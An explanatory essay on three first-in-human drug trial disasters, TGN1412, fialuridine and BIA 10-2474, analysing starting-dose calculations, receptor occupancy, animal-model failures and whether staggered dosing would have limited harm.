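Cancer trials usually start well below the dose that causes serious harm, so investigators have several steps in which to notice a problem. But in the first-in-human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system, all six men who received the starting dose on 13 March 2006 were in intensive care within about 16 hours. Per kilogram of body weight, they received one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, yet it probably bound most of the drug's targets in their blood.

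### The day of the trial

TeGenero, a small German company, had developed the antibody. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Eight healthy men took part. Six received 0.1 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, and two received a placebo. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) lists the infusion times, and the hospital's doctors later published how long each man spent in intensive care:

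| Infusion began | Treatment | Days in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 8.4 mg | 7 |
| 08:10 | Placebo | – |
| 08:20 | 6.8 mg | 4 |
| 08:30 | 8.8 mg | 11 |
| 08:40 | 8.2 mg | 21 |
| 08:50 | 7.2 mg | 5 |
| 09:00 | 8.2 mg | 7 |
| 09:10 | Placebo | – |

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is the doctors' account. Five of the six men developed a severe headache, after a median of 60 minutes, and all six had lower back pain within 95 minutes. Four shivered violently. After about four hours the men's blood pressure fell, and then their temperatures rose to around 40°C. At five hours one man was struggling to breathe, and an X-ray showed shadows on his lungs.

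The men were having a cytokine storm. Cytokines are proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, and a sudden excess of them can make blood vessels leak and organs fail. Tumour necrosis factor alpha (TNF-α) was one of the first to appear. Its median level rose from about 3 picograms per millilitre before the infusion to 1,760 after one hour and 4,676 after four. By eight hours, about 97 per cent of the men's lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had disappeared from their blood.

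The man infused at 08:40 seemed to recover at first, but 12 hours after the infusion his lungs were failing and doctors put him on a ventilator. About four hours later they moved the other five to intensive care, fearing they would deteriorate too. All six needed dialysis, and a second man needed a ventilator. They all survived. *Immune reconstitution and clinical recovery following anti-CD28 antibody (TGN1412)-induced cytokine storm* (Panoskaltsis, McCarthy and colleagues, 2020) describes two years of follow-up. All six developed problems with concentration and memory, three had mild to moderate depression, and one needed amputations because of gangrene.

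The British medicines regulator found that Parexel had given the correct dose of an uncontaminated drug, according to BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reported that a government expert group then concluded that the antibody caused the storm by acting on its intended target.

Before the trial, an immunologist wrote to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but that staff would closely monitor the men's cytokine levels. The Royal Statistical Society notes that the results of those tests may not have been available in the unit that day. Blood samples from eight hours after the infusions went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors also could not use those results as the men got worse. The ethics committee had asked about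 payments to volunteers and screening for tuberculosis, but neither it nor the regulator's medical assessor had questioned the ten-minute interval between infusions.

### What the antibody was meant to do

A T cell normally needs two signals before it attacks. The first comes when its T cell receptor recognises a target, such as a fragment of a virus. The second comes through CD28, another molecule on the cell's surface. TGN1412 was a "superagonist", an antibody that stimulates CD28 so strongly that the T cell becomes active without the first signal.

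TeGenero wanted to use this effect to calm the immune system. Regulatory T cells restrain other T cells, and in diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis they may be too few or work poorly. In rats, low doses of a similar antibody activated only the regulatory cells. Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016) list successful experiments in rodents with arthritis, type 1 diabetes and a disease resembling multiple sclerosis, none with noticeable side effects. Several of these researchers work for the company that later took over TGN1412.

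But most T cells carry CD28, including those that cause inflammation. The Royal Statistical Society thought the root cause of the disaster might be the failure to explain why the antibody favoured regulatory cells.

In *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* (2018), Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues tested the explanation that the antibody amplifies whatever signal a T cell is already receiving through its T cell receptor. Regulatory T cells recognise the body's own molecules, so they always receive a fairly strong signal and need little amplification. In a dish, ordinary mouse T cells needed about ten times as much antibody as regulatory cells to multiply. The researchers also put both kinds of cell into mice that could not display the body's own molecules properly, where the regulatory cells lost their advantage at low doses. On this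 account, the antibody favours regulatory T cells only below a certain dose. The 2006 trial needed to start below that dose, but nobody had measured it in human cells.

### From 50 mg/kg in macaques to 0.1 mg/kg in people

TeGenero chose the starting dose by a standard method based on the NOAEL, the highest harmless dose in animals. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*, sets out the steps:

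1. Cynomolgus macaques tolerated 50 mg/kg, which became the NOAEL.
2. Larger animals generally need less of a drug per kilogram, so the method scales doses by body surface area. This gave a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg.
3. Dividing by the usual safety factor of 10 gave 1.6 mg/kg.
4. TeGenero raised the safety factor to 160, which gave 0.1 mg/kg.

The company was therefore much more cautious than the method required. The calculation could also have corrected for how much of the drug people would be exposed to and for how strongly it acts in people compared with macaques. Sims, an industry toxicologist, marks both corrections as "not done".

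A safety factor can compensate for people being somewhat more sensitive than the animals, but not for the animals being unable to have the harmful reaction. In that case the NOAEL mostly reflects how much of the drug the researchers chose to inject. If TeGenero had given macaques 500 mg/kg and seen no harm, the same calculation would have set the starting dose at 1 mg/kg, ten times the dose that put six men in intensive care.

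### How many receptors the dose bound

Researchers can also judge a starting dose by estimating receptor occupancy, the fraction of target receptors bound by the drug. The formula is the same as for targeted cancer drugs, C/(C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that binds half the targets.

A 70 kg man given 0.1 mg/kg receives 7 mg of antibody. If it spreads through 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood, there are 2.8 mg in each litre. One mole of the antibody weighs about 150,000 grams, so the concentration is

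C = 0.0028 g/L ÷ 150,000 g/mol ≈ 18.7 nanomolar (nM).

Sims uses a K of 1.88 nM, which gives

18.7/(18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 0.91.

About nine in ten CD28 molecules in the blood would have had antibody attached. To bind only one in ten, C would have to be K/9, or about 0.21 nM. That is some 90 times lower and corresponds to a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. With the same values, the formula gives these results for other doses:

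| Dose, mg/kg | Where it comes from | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Lowest dose in the antibody's second trial | 1% |
| 0.001 | Starting dose that Sims calculates | 9% |
| 0.007 | Highest dose in the second trial | 41% |
| 0.1 | Starting dose in 2006 | 91% |
| 1.6 | Macaque result with the usual safety factor | 99% |
| 16 | Human equivalent of the macaque dose | 99.9% |

The largest increase in receptor occupancy is from zero to the first dose, 0.1 mg/kg. Raising the dose 160-fold from there, to 16 mg/kg, adds only 9 percentage points. Parexel planned to treat four groups of eight, so three more groups would have received higher doses that bound few additional receptors.

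The danger of high occupancy depends on what the drug does to its receptor. A drug that blocks a receptor may have to occupy nearly all copies of it before it has much effect, and Sims considers 90 per cent occupancy a reasonable starting point. TGN1412 activated its receptor, and each activated T cell could release cytokines that act on many other cells. For a drug like that, Sims suggests starting below 10 per cent unless there is good evidence that more is safe.

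The official investigation estimated that the 2006 dose bound 86.2 to 90.9 per cent of the receptors. In *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008) measured the binding with flow cytometry, which detects fluorescent labels on cells as they pass one at a time through a laser beam. They found that about 45 to 80 per cent of the receptors were occupied under the same conditions.

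The error is smaller with the lower figures, but it remains. If binding follows the same formula, 45 per cent occupancy implies a K of about 23 nM, and 80 per cent implies about 4.7 nM. The dose that binds one receptor in ten would then be between roughly 0.003 and 0.014 mg/kg, 7 to 36 times lower than the dose the men received.

Laboratory tests also suggest that the effect was near its maximum. Langenhorst and colleagues report that human cells exposed to the concentrations reached in 2006 release as much inflammatory cytokine as the antibody can induce. Occupancy well below 90 per cent could have produced this result if the cells respond fully before all their receptors are bound.

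Some of the evidence for a lower dose existed before the trial. In 2003, Lühder and colleagues reported that the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was made caused human T cells to multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Sims calculates that a dose of about 0.003 mg/kg would produce that concentration in a man's plasma. That is about one-thirtieth of the starting dose TeGenero used, though nobody knew whether TGN1412 was exactly as potent as the mouse version.

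### Why the animals stayed well

Macaques seemed a suitable test species. TGN1412 binds to their CD28 as tightly as to human CD28, and the animals responded to it with a temporary rise in lymphocytes. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) found that the outer part of CD28 was identical in people and in the 25 monkeys tested. But the antibody raised calcium levels, an early sign of activation, inside human T cells and not inside the monkeys' T cells.

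Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*, looked for the type of cell responsible. They labelled blood cells with fluorescent markers, some to identify the type of cell and others to show which cytokines it contained. The most informative reaction was in human CD4+ effector memory T cells, which are left over from earlier infections and respond quickly if the same infection returns. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the species used for safety tests, so TGN1412 could not bind to them in those animals.

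Macaque T cells lose CD28 only when they develop into effector memory cells, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* (2016). That would explain why the monkeys' lymphocytes multiplied without a cytokine storm, and why binding tests did not reveal the problem.

Rodents were unhelpful for a different reason. Laboratory mice and rats live in very clean conditions with few infections, so they have few effector memory T cells. Langenhorst and colleagues add that regulatory T cells keep these few under control, even at high doses of the antibody. When researchers first removed the regulatory cells from mice, a similar antibody did cause the release of inflammatory cytokines into the blood.

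Tests in baboons or in mice that carry human immune cells might have revealed the danger. Baboons have CD28 on their effector memory T cells, and the mice release human cytokines when they receive TGN1412.

The macaque studies may also have contained a faint warning. The review *TGN1412* (2010) points to a slight release of cytokines in primates and argues that it should have prompted more caution, but Suntharalingam and colleagues describe the animal studies as showing no detectable inflammatory effects. A slight rise in cytokines in healthy monkeys at 500 times the human dose would have looked reassuring to anyone who didn't know that the most dangerous cells couldn't respond in monkeys.

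### Blood tests that missed the reaction

Tests on human blood avoid the species problem, but the usual test also failed to reveal the danger. Researchers add the dissolved antibody to a donor's white blood cells and measure the cytokines the cells release, and TGN1412 had almost no effect.

After the trial, Richard Stebbings and colleagues at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control tried several versions of the test. *Perspective of using in vitro models to understand immunotherapy-induced cytokine release syndrome* (2026) reports that dissolved TGN1412 failed again, even when they added a second antibody that attaches to it. The cells reacted strongly only when they fixed TGN1412 to a surface.

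Stebbings, in *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster cytokine storm correlated with IL-2 release*, describes a later form of the test. The researchers coat small plastic wells with one microgram of antibody for an hour, then add white blood cells and measure several cytokines. They compared TGN1412 with alemtuzumab and muromonab-CD3, two approved antibodies that cause weaker cytokine reactions in patients, and with harmless control antibodies of two classes, IgG1 and IgG4. These are the average levels, in picograms per millilitre:

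| Antibody | Interleukin-2 | Interferon gamma | TNF-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4 control | 10 | 3 | 25 |
| IgG1 control | 42 | 59 | 726 |
| Alemtuzumab | 42 | 89 | 1,972 |
| Muromonab-CD3 | 2,781 | 18,013 | 9,855 |
| TGN1412 | 8,600 | 30,748 | 11,314 |

TGN1412 is an IgG4 antibody, so it should be compared with the first row. It raised interleukin-2 (IL-2) about 900-fold. IL-2 also separated TGN1412 from muromonab-CD3 more clearly than TNF-α did. Stebbings concludes that the severity of a reaction in patients is associated with IL-2 release, though three drugs are not much evidence for that. Alemtuzumab causes reactions in patients but produced no more IL-2 than the IgG1 control, so a laboratory that measured only IL-2 would have missed the risk. Stebbings recommends testing dissolved antibody to detect reactions that arise through other mechanisms, so a careful developer needs more than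 one version of the test.

Fixing the antibody to plastic shows that it is dangerous, but not at what dose, because patients receive it dissolved. A research group in Würzburg, where TeGenero had begun, therefore looked for a way to make blood cells respond to dissolved TGN1412. In lymph nodes and other tissues, T cells constantly receive weak signals from the cells they touch. They lose these signals in the blood, which leaves TGN1412 nothing to amplify. In the group's "Restore" test, researchers keep white blood cells packed together at ten million per millilitre for two days, then return them to a normal density and add the antibody. The cells recover their sensitivity and release cytokines much as the men's cells did in 2006.

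Researchers disagree about why this works. *Impact of Human FcγR Gene Polymorphisms on IgG-Triggered Cytokine Release* (2019) attributes the response to monocytes, another kind of white blood cell. When packed together, monocytes make more of a receptor that grips the stem of the antibody, which may hold TGN1412 in place much as plastic does. *Living in LALA land* (2024) likewise argues that earlier explanations underestimated the role of such receptors. The response could require both a firmer grip on the antibody and contact between T cells.

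These tests are good evidence that human cells could have revealed the danger in 2006, but weaker evidence that a developer would have found it, because the researchers knew what TGN1412 had done and kept changing the method until it reproduced the reaction. A developer whose new antibody causes no reaction in the test has no known reaction to reproduce. According to the 2026 review, the FDA now considers these tests suitable for a wider range of immune therapies.

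### The second trial

TeGenero became insolvent after the 2006 trial. Another company, TheraMAB, took over the antibody, renamed it TAB08 and used the Restore test to look for a safe dose. Tabares, Berr and colleagues (2014) report in *Human regulatory T cells are selectively activated by low-dose application* that a range of low concentrations activated regulatory T cells without making other T cells release inflammatory cytokines. At higher concentrations, a steroid blocked the inflammatory reaction while many regulatory cells still responded, which suggested that steroids could treat volunteers who had such a reaction.

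The new trial ran from November 2011 to June 2013 at a hospital in Yaroslavl, Russia, according to DecenTrialz's *Open Label Phase 1 Pharmacokinetics and Tolerability Study of Single TAB08 Administration*. It enrolled 31 healthy men, who each received a single infusion, and had no placebo group. The first dose was 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the 2006 dose. The investigators monitored each man carefully and gradually raised the dose to 7 micrograms per kilogram, about a fourteenth of the 2006 dose.

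None of the men had adverse effects, and their inflammatory cytokines stayed at normal levels. As the dose rose, their blood began to contain interleukin-10, an anti-inflammatory cytokine that regulatory T cells release, and at the highest doses every volunteer showed this response. The drug was therefore having the effect TeGenero had hoped for, at doses far below the one the company had chosen.

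By the formula used above, the top dose bound about 40 per cent of the CD28 molecules in the blood. A limit of 10 per cent would thus have been more cautious than necessary for these men, though nobody could have known this in 2006. The antibody goes from harmless to life-threatening somewhere between 0.007 and 0.1 mg/kg, a 14-fold range that the trial didn't explore.

The volunteers were also a selected group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Open Label Phase 1 Pharmacokinetics and Tolerability Study of Single TAB08 Administration* lists a strong inflammatory response in the Restore test as a reason for excluding someone. This was a sensible precaution, because it checked each man's own cells for a warning sign before he received the drug. But the trial therefore shows what happened to people whose cells had reacted mildly, and the general population may include people who are more sensitive.

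TheraMAB then gave repeated doses to 18 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Tyrsin and colleagues report that most improved by at least 20 per cent on a standard scale and some had brief fevers with a rise in interleukin-6, an inflammatory cytokine. They note that a double-blind trial would have to confirm the benefit. Another study was designed to raise the dose in patients with advanced solid tumours, using the 3+3 rule, until it reached the maximum tolerated dose. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Dose escalation study of TAB08 in patients with advanced solid neoplasms* gives its enrolment as 12.

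### Would dosing one man at a time have been enough?

Soon after the trial, critics argued that Parexel should have given the drug to one man and waited before treating the next. The BMJ pointed out that the regulator's inquiry did not comment on this suggestion. The Royal Statistical Society's report discussed the suggestion and drew particular attention to the five men treated after the first.

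The timings support the critics. No man had a headache until at least 50 minutes after his infusion, so the first man's headache could not have begun before 08:50, when the fifth man was starting to receive the drug. If it began at the median time of 60 minutes, the sixth man's infusion was starting too. All six men had back pain within 95 minutes, so if the trial had waited two hours after the first infusion, the first man would have had symptoms before anyone else received TGN1412.

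Staff would still have had to recognise those symptoms as a reason to stop. A headache and a sore back are common complaints, although violent shivering would have been harder to dismiss. The men's blood pressure did not fall until at least three and a half hours after their infusions. If staff had waited two hours and thought little of the first man's symptoms, the next man would have received the drug at 10:00, at least an hour and a half before the first man's blood pressure dropped. Waiting until the following day would have removed most of the doubt, because by then the first man would have been in intensive care.

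The placebo creates another difficulty, because one man in each group of four received it and neither the staff nor the volunteers were supposed to know which. If the staff had treated one man, waited, and then treated the other seven together, the first man would have had a one in four chance of receiving salt water. In that case, his good health would have shown nothing about the antibody's safety, and six men would then have received it within about an hour. Treating every man separately avoids this problem, and so does starting with a pair in which at least one man receives the drug.

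Waiting after the first man's dose would have protected the others partly because TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it. If it had caused a cytokine storm in only one man in three, the first man would have had a two-in-three chance of staying well, and the staff would then have gone on to dose the others.

The first volunteer received 8.4 mg at 08:00 and spent seven days in intensive care. Waiting longer before dosing the next man would not have protected the first, because his own dose would have been the same. Dosing one man at a time could have reduced the number of men seriously harmed from six to one, but only a lower dose could have reduced it to none.

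All six men would probably have been unharmed by 0.001 mg/kg, even at ten-minute intervals, because the volunteers in Yaroslavl tolerated seven times as much. But Sims warns that escalation eventually reaches doses at which a drug has strong effects, however low it starts. With tenfold steps, the third group would have received 0.1 mg/kg, the same dose as the men at Northwick Park. Doubling the dose each time would have included several doses between the highest now known to be harmless and the one that caused the cytokine storm, and a longer interval between volunteers would have limited the number exposed before the first reaction appeared.

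Sims also suggests dividing a dose over three days, with 10 per cent on the first, 30 per cent on the second and 60 per cent on the third, so that doctors can stop before a volunteer has received all of it. By the formula above, a tenth of the 2006 dose would have bound about half of the receptors. It was also slightly more than anyone received in Yaroslavl. Splitting the dose might have made the first man's reaction milder, but the trial would still have started at a dose that nobody had shown to be safe.

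## Harm that arrived late: fialuridine in 1993 and BIA 10-2474 in 2016

The men who received TGN1412 fell ill within hours, so a pause of one day between volunteers would have protected most of them. In two other trials, the harm took longer to appear. In 1993, patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took a hepatitis drug called fialuridine for about nine weeks before serious side effects began, and five of the fifteen died. In 2016, healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, took a drug called BIA 10-2474 every day, and the first fell ill on the fifth day. In both cases, other people had already taken larger doses for a shorter time with few side effects.

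### Fialuridine: lower doses for longer

Hepatitis B is a virus that can scar the liver and cause cancer. In the early 1990s, the only approved treatment was interferon, which suppressed the virus in about a third of patients and had to be injected. Fialuridine was a drug that could be taken by mouth. It resembles a building block of DNA, so the virus builds it into its own DNA, which disrupts copying.

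The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), by a US advisory body, describes how the treatment grew longer from one trial to the next. The last column is the daily dose multiplied by the number of days:

| Trial | People | Daily dose, mg/kg | Length | Highest total dose, mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with HIV, many of whom also had hepatitis B | 43 | 0.1 to 1.7 | 14 days | 24 |
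| Hepatitis B, 1992 | 24 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 28 days | 14 |
| Hepatitis B, 1993 | 15 | 0.1 or 0.25 | 24 weeks (planned) | 42 |

The investigators lowered the daily dose as they lengthened the treatment, but the planned total still tripled between the last two trials. In the 28-day trial, virus levels had fallen by 70 to 95 per cent in the three highest dose groups, and nobody had side effects bad enough to change the dose. The virus later came back in most patients, which seemed a good reason to treat them for longer.

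In 1992, the investigators checked each dose before trying the next. In 1993, they already had a list of willing patients from the earlier trial, and ten of them started between 23 March and 21 April. The Institute of Medicine describes this as a "bolus" of patients who started without the usual delay for observing side effects.

For eight weeks the patients had only fairly mild complaints. In early June their nausea, vomiting and cramps got worse, and three of the ten soon stopped taking the drug. The investigators met on 22 June and decided to carry on for another week, because virus levels had fallen in all ten patients and become undetectable in six. Three days later, a man who had stopped taking fialuridine on 8 June arrived at an emergency room in shock, with his liver and kidneys failing. The investigators halted the trial the next morning.

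The damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. One man had no new complaints on 26 June and his liver was still working well, but he died on 16 July. Seven of the ten patients developed liver failure. Five of them died by the end of August, and the other two survived with transplanted livers. Another five patients, who had started in June, stayed well.

### How the drug did its damage

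Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have their own DNA, which cells copy with an enzyme called DNA polymerase gamma. In laboratory experiments that the Institute of Medicine describes, a form of fialuridine strongly inhibited this enzyme. Without new mitochondrial DNA, a cell can't replace some of the proteins it needs to get energy from food, so it burns less fat and makes more lactic acid. This fits the fat droplets in the liver, lactic acid in the blood, and nerve and muscle damage that doctors found in the patients.

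It would also explain the delay, because a cell can function for a while on the mitochondrial proteins it already has. But the mechanism was still uncertain in 1995. Other experiments showed that fialuridine could raise lactic acid at doses too low, or over periods too short, to stop the copying of mitochondrial DNA. According to the review *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*, further studies did find less mitochondrial DNA and abnormal mitochondria.

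The drug also stayed in the body for longer than anyone had known. Early measurements gave it a half-life of 1 to 4 hours, but a test a hundred times more sensitive, available only from June 1993, showed a half-life of 29 hours. The patients took a dose about every eight hours, so 83 per cent of a dose would remain when they took the next. The amount in the body would build up to at most six times a single dose, and would get close to that level within about a week. Build-up in the blood therefore can't by itself explain a delay of nine weeks. Damage inside the cells must have kept increasing after the blood level settled.

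Animal tests missed fialuridine's danger partly because some species were much less sensitive to it. After the trial, the drug's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, gave rats up to about 1,000 times the human dose for ten weeks. All of them survived, with abnormal mitochondria but no liver failure. Dogs given 3 mg/kg a day for 90 days and monkeys given 25 mg/kg a day for 30 days showed no significant damage.

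Woodchucks are sensitive to fialuridine, but the first study in them was too short to show it. They catch a close relative of the hepatitis B virus, and researchers at Cornell University treated some for 28 days in a study that ended a week after the NIH trial began. Two of the six animals on the higher dose had fat in their livers, but so did one of the six on placebo. In 1994, the researchers gave the same daily dose for 12 weeks, and every treated animal died or had to be put down 78 to 111 days after the first dose.

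### Was it the total dose or the time?

These are the amounts of fialuridine that the seven most seriously ill patients received, in milligrams, along with those for a man from the 1992 trial whom the investigators called patient 4D:

| Patient | 28-day course, 1992 | Long course, 1993 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247 | 1,366 | Died |
| 2 | 476 | 1,218 | Died |
| 3 | 121 | 678 | Liver transplant |
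| 4 | 134 | 628 | Died |
| 6 | 115 | 551 | Died |
| 7 | 1,353 | 1,753 | Died |
| 10 | 154 | 1,716 | Liver transplant |
| 4D | 1,756 | – | Died in January 1993 |

Total dose alone was a poor predictor of who would become seriously ill. Patient 6 died after taking 666 mg over two courses. Patient 7 had taken twice as much in 28 days in 1992, tolerated it well, and became seriously ill only after 75 more days of treatment. The length of treatment seems to have mattered, though some people were probably also more sensitive than others. The Institute of Medicine thought the trials could not separate the effect of treatment length from that of total dose, because patients who took the drug for longer usually took more of it.

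All seven had taken fialuridine before, which might have made them more vulnerable. But a single 12-week course killed the woodchucks, which suggests that the drug could be lethal without earlier exposure.

### Warnings that had another explanation

Doctors normally detect liver damage by measuring enzymes that leak into the blood from injured liver cells. In hepatitis B, the same enzymes often rise when the immune system is clearing the virus, a reaction called a flare. In the 1992 trial, eight of the nine patients whose virus became undetectable had a flare. For the 1993 trial, the investigators, the sponsors and the FDA discussed the problem at length and decided to leave enzyme levels out of the rules for reducing the dose, because they didn't want to stop treatment in patients it was helping.

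Even without this apparent mistake, the enzymes would have been a poor warning of the danger. In the seven patients with severe damage, they rose on average to less than twice their starting level, and in patient 4 they fell by more than half. Bilirubin eventually rose more than tenfold, but it was still normal in most of the patients while they were taking the drug.

Two healthy volunteers in another 1993 study also had raised liver enzymes, even though neither had hepatitis. Critics later argued that Eli Lilly should have stopped every fialuridine trial at that point. The Institute of Medicine disagreed, because both volunteers felt well and had received only about 10 mg, far less than earlier patients had tolerated.

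Patient 4D's case was a much better warning, because he had almost all the problems that patients in the next trial would have. He finished his 28-day course on 2 September 1992. In October he had nausea and numb feet, and in November surgeons removed his gallbladder, against the advice of the NIH doctors. He then developed lactic acidosis (too much lactic acid in the blood) and died on 6 January 1993. The autopsy found fat droplets in his liver and an inflamed pancreas.

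A liver sample taken during his operation showed little change from before he took the drug, so the investigators blamed his death on the surgery or the anaesthetic. They still told everyone joining the 1993 trial that fialuridine might have killed him. Because they remembered his case, they recognised the next one within hours. But a suspicion strong enough to mention to every patient arguably also justified starting with two or three patients instead of ten.

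### What the reviews concluded

In November 1993, an FDA task force reported on its review of the earlier trials. It had assumed that the drug caused every large rise in liver enzymes, and every liver or pancreas problem within six months of treatment. On that basis, 24 of 79 people had shown signs of liver damage. The task force wanted drug companies to make this worst-case assumption routinely and then try to refute it.

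The NIH's own panel reached the opposite conclusion in 1994, calling the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The FDA had just warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting rules and that following the rules could have led to more caution. The FDA replied that the two groups had addressed different questions, The Pharma Letter reported.

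In 1995 the Institute of Medicine largely sided with the NIH. It found no negligence and objected strongly to worst-case analysis, because patients with AIDS or hepatitis often get worse whatever drug they take. It also compared the deaths in each trial with the number expected without the drug, and only the 1993 trial stood out. In the 28-day trial, if 2 to 4 per cent of hepatitis B patients die each year, the chance of at least one death among 24 people in six months is between 21 and 38 per cent. One death in that trial was therefore unremarkable, although the medical details of Patient 4D's death were very unusual.

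The comparison is less reassuring for four patients in the 14-day trial who took a second course. Three of them died within six months. At the death rates the Institute of Medicine assumed for people with HIV, 10 to 20 per cent a year, the chance of three or more deaths among four people in that time is below half a per cent. Picking out these four after the fact exaggerates the evidence, and each had other illnesses or took other drugs that could explain what happened. The investigators didn't hear of one death until July 1993. The chance of two or more deaths, the number they knew about before then, is roughly 1 to 5 per cent, which might have been a reason to ask whether repeated treatment was dangerous.

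The reviewers agreed more about how to run future trials. The NIH panel recommended that long trials start only 20 to 25 per cent of their patients each month, and the Institute of Medicine supported staggered entry. The Institute admitted that this would have helped only a little in 1993, shortening treatment by a month for half of those harmed. Serious illness took about three months to appear, so patients starting a month apart would still have been well into treatment when the first one collapsed.

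### BIA 10-2474: fifty milligrams a day

BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. The Portuguese company Bial hoped the drug would treat conditions such as pain and anxiety. It hired Biotrial, a contract research company, to run the first-in-human trial in Rennes.

Biotrial began with single doses of 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg, each in a new group of volunteers. It also tested whether food changed how the body absorbed the drug. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports no serious adverse events in either part. Other groups were then to take the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and finally 50 mg. The first four of these groups also had no serious events, according to the regulator's chronology in Le Quotidien du Médecin (2016).

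Six men in the last group started taking 50 mg of BIA 10-2474 a day on 6 January 2016. One of them went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose. Staff gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning and stopped dosing only later that day. The man who had gone to hospital died on 17 January. Four of the others suffered brain damage, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016).

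It is hard to know how much the sixth dose mattered, because the man who died had taken only five and the other men had already received as many. But when a volunteer goes to hospital during a trial, there is a clear reason to delay the next dose until doctors know what is wrong with him, and a day's delay in a ten-day course would have done the trial almost no harm.

### Past the point of full effect

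An expert committee convened by the French medicines regulator, ANSM, criticised how far Biotrial had raised the dose. In its final report, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, the committee blamed repeated doses well above those that already blocked FAAH completely and for a long time.

The trial went past the useful dose because its decisions depended on side effects. Each group stayed well, so the next group got more. There is a good reason to go somewhat past the useful dose, because some future patients will take too much or clear the drug slowly, and doctors need to know whether there is a safety margin. But that doesn't determine how far to go, a question European regulators addressed in their 2017 guideline.

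The simple binding formula used earlier for TGN1412 shows why the extra drug can be dangerous. Suppose that a drug binds its target at low concentrations, and some other protein only at concentrations 1,000 times higher. These are the shares of each that it would occupy:

| Concentration, relative to the level that binds half the target | Target | Other protein |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
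| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

From the second row to the third, the drug's effect on its target hardly changes, but the drug binds more than five times as much of the other protein. At Northwick Park, the drug caused harm by acting on its target, even at a low dose. In Rennes, the volunteers tolerated a complete block of the target, and the harm apparently came from something else.

The committee also thought the last step in each series was too big. It multiplied the dose by two and a half, while most of the earlier steps had doubled it. According to the committee's report, as quoted by Le Quotidien du Médecin, common sense would have called for smaller steps near the end.

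### What probably went wrong in Rennes

In March 2016 the committee concluded that blocking FAAH could not alone explain the accident, according to ANSM's *“FAAH inhibitors” CSST Summary of conclusions* (2016). The committee suspected the BIA 10-2474 molecule itself. In its final report in April, it cited the drug's poor specificity (its tendency to act on proteins other than FAAH) and a probable gradual build-up in the brain.

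Later laboratory work supports the first suspicion. *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions* describes reports that the drug acted on several other targets, which probably disrupted the cells' metabolism and killed them. *Beyond Body Weight* identifies lipases, enzymes that break down fats, among those targets. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that hundreds of volunteers and patients have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm, and that US and European regulators concluded that the toxicity was specific to this drug. Inhibiting FAAH is therefore unlikely to have caused the harm, but this evidence doesn't show which of the other targets was responsible.

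Accounts of the animal studies differ. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Essai clinique mortel* (2016) says the committee could not explain why animals had not shown this toxicity and did not think the drug had looked risky in advance. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* mentions several animal deaths, and weakness and ataxia (poor coordination) even below toxic doses. Deaths are not surprising in studies that raise the dose to find out how much animals can tolerate. Ataxia is more interesting because it can signal a problem in the brain, but many drugs that act on the brain cause it at high doses.

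A build-up would explain why 50 mg a day harmed people when 100 mg at once had not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 per cent of the drug in the brain on one day is still there the next. These are the amounts present just after each dose, counting each dose in full:

| Dosing | Amount present, mg |
|---|---|
| 100 mg once | 100 |
| 20 mg a day, tenth day | 89 |
| 50 mg a day, first day | 50 |
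| 50 mg a day, second day | 90 |
| 50 mg a day, third day | 122 |
| 50 mg a day, fifth day | 168 |

If the drug became dangerous at around 150 mg, every earlier group would have been safe, and the last group would have reached the danger level on the fifth day. Nobody measured the drug in the volunteers' brains, so the real figures may be quite different. But the accident can be explained without a sudden change in the drug's behaviour. The single-dose tests had reached 100 mg, and on these figures the 50 mg group passed that level on the third day without anyone deciding to go higher.

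### How long a wait would have helped

Patient 4D became seriously ill months after his treatment ended. To catch a delayed effect like this, investigators have to keep watching people after the last dose, and finish before dosing the next group. Watching people who took a single dose will not reveal an effect that builds up with each dose. Even if Biotrial had spent a year following the group that took a single 100 mg dose, it would probably have seen nothing. To catch that kind of effect, someone has to take repeated doses well before everyone else.

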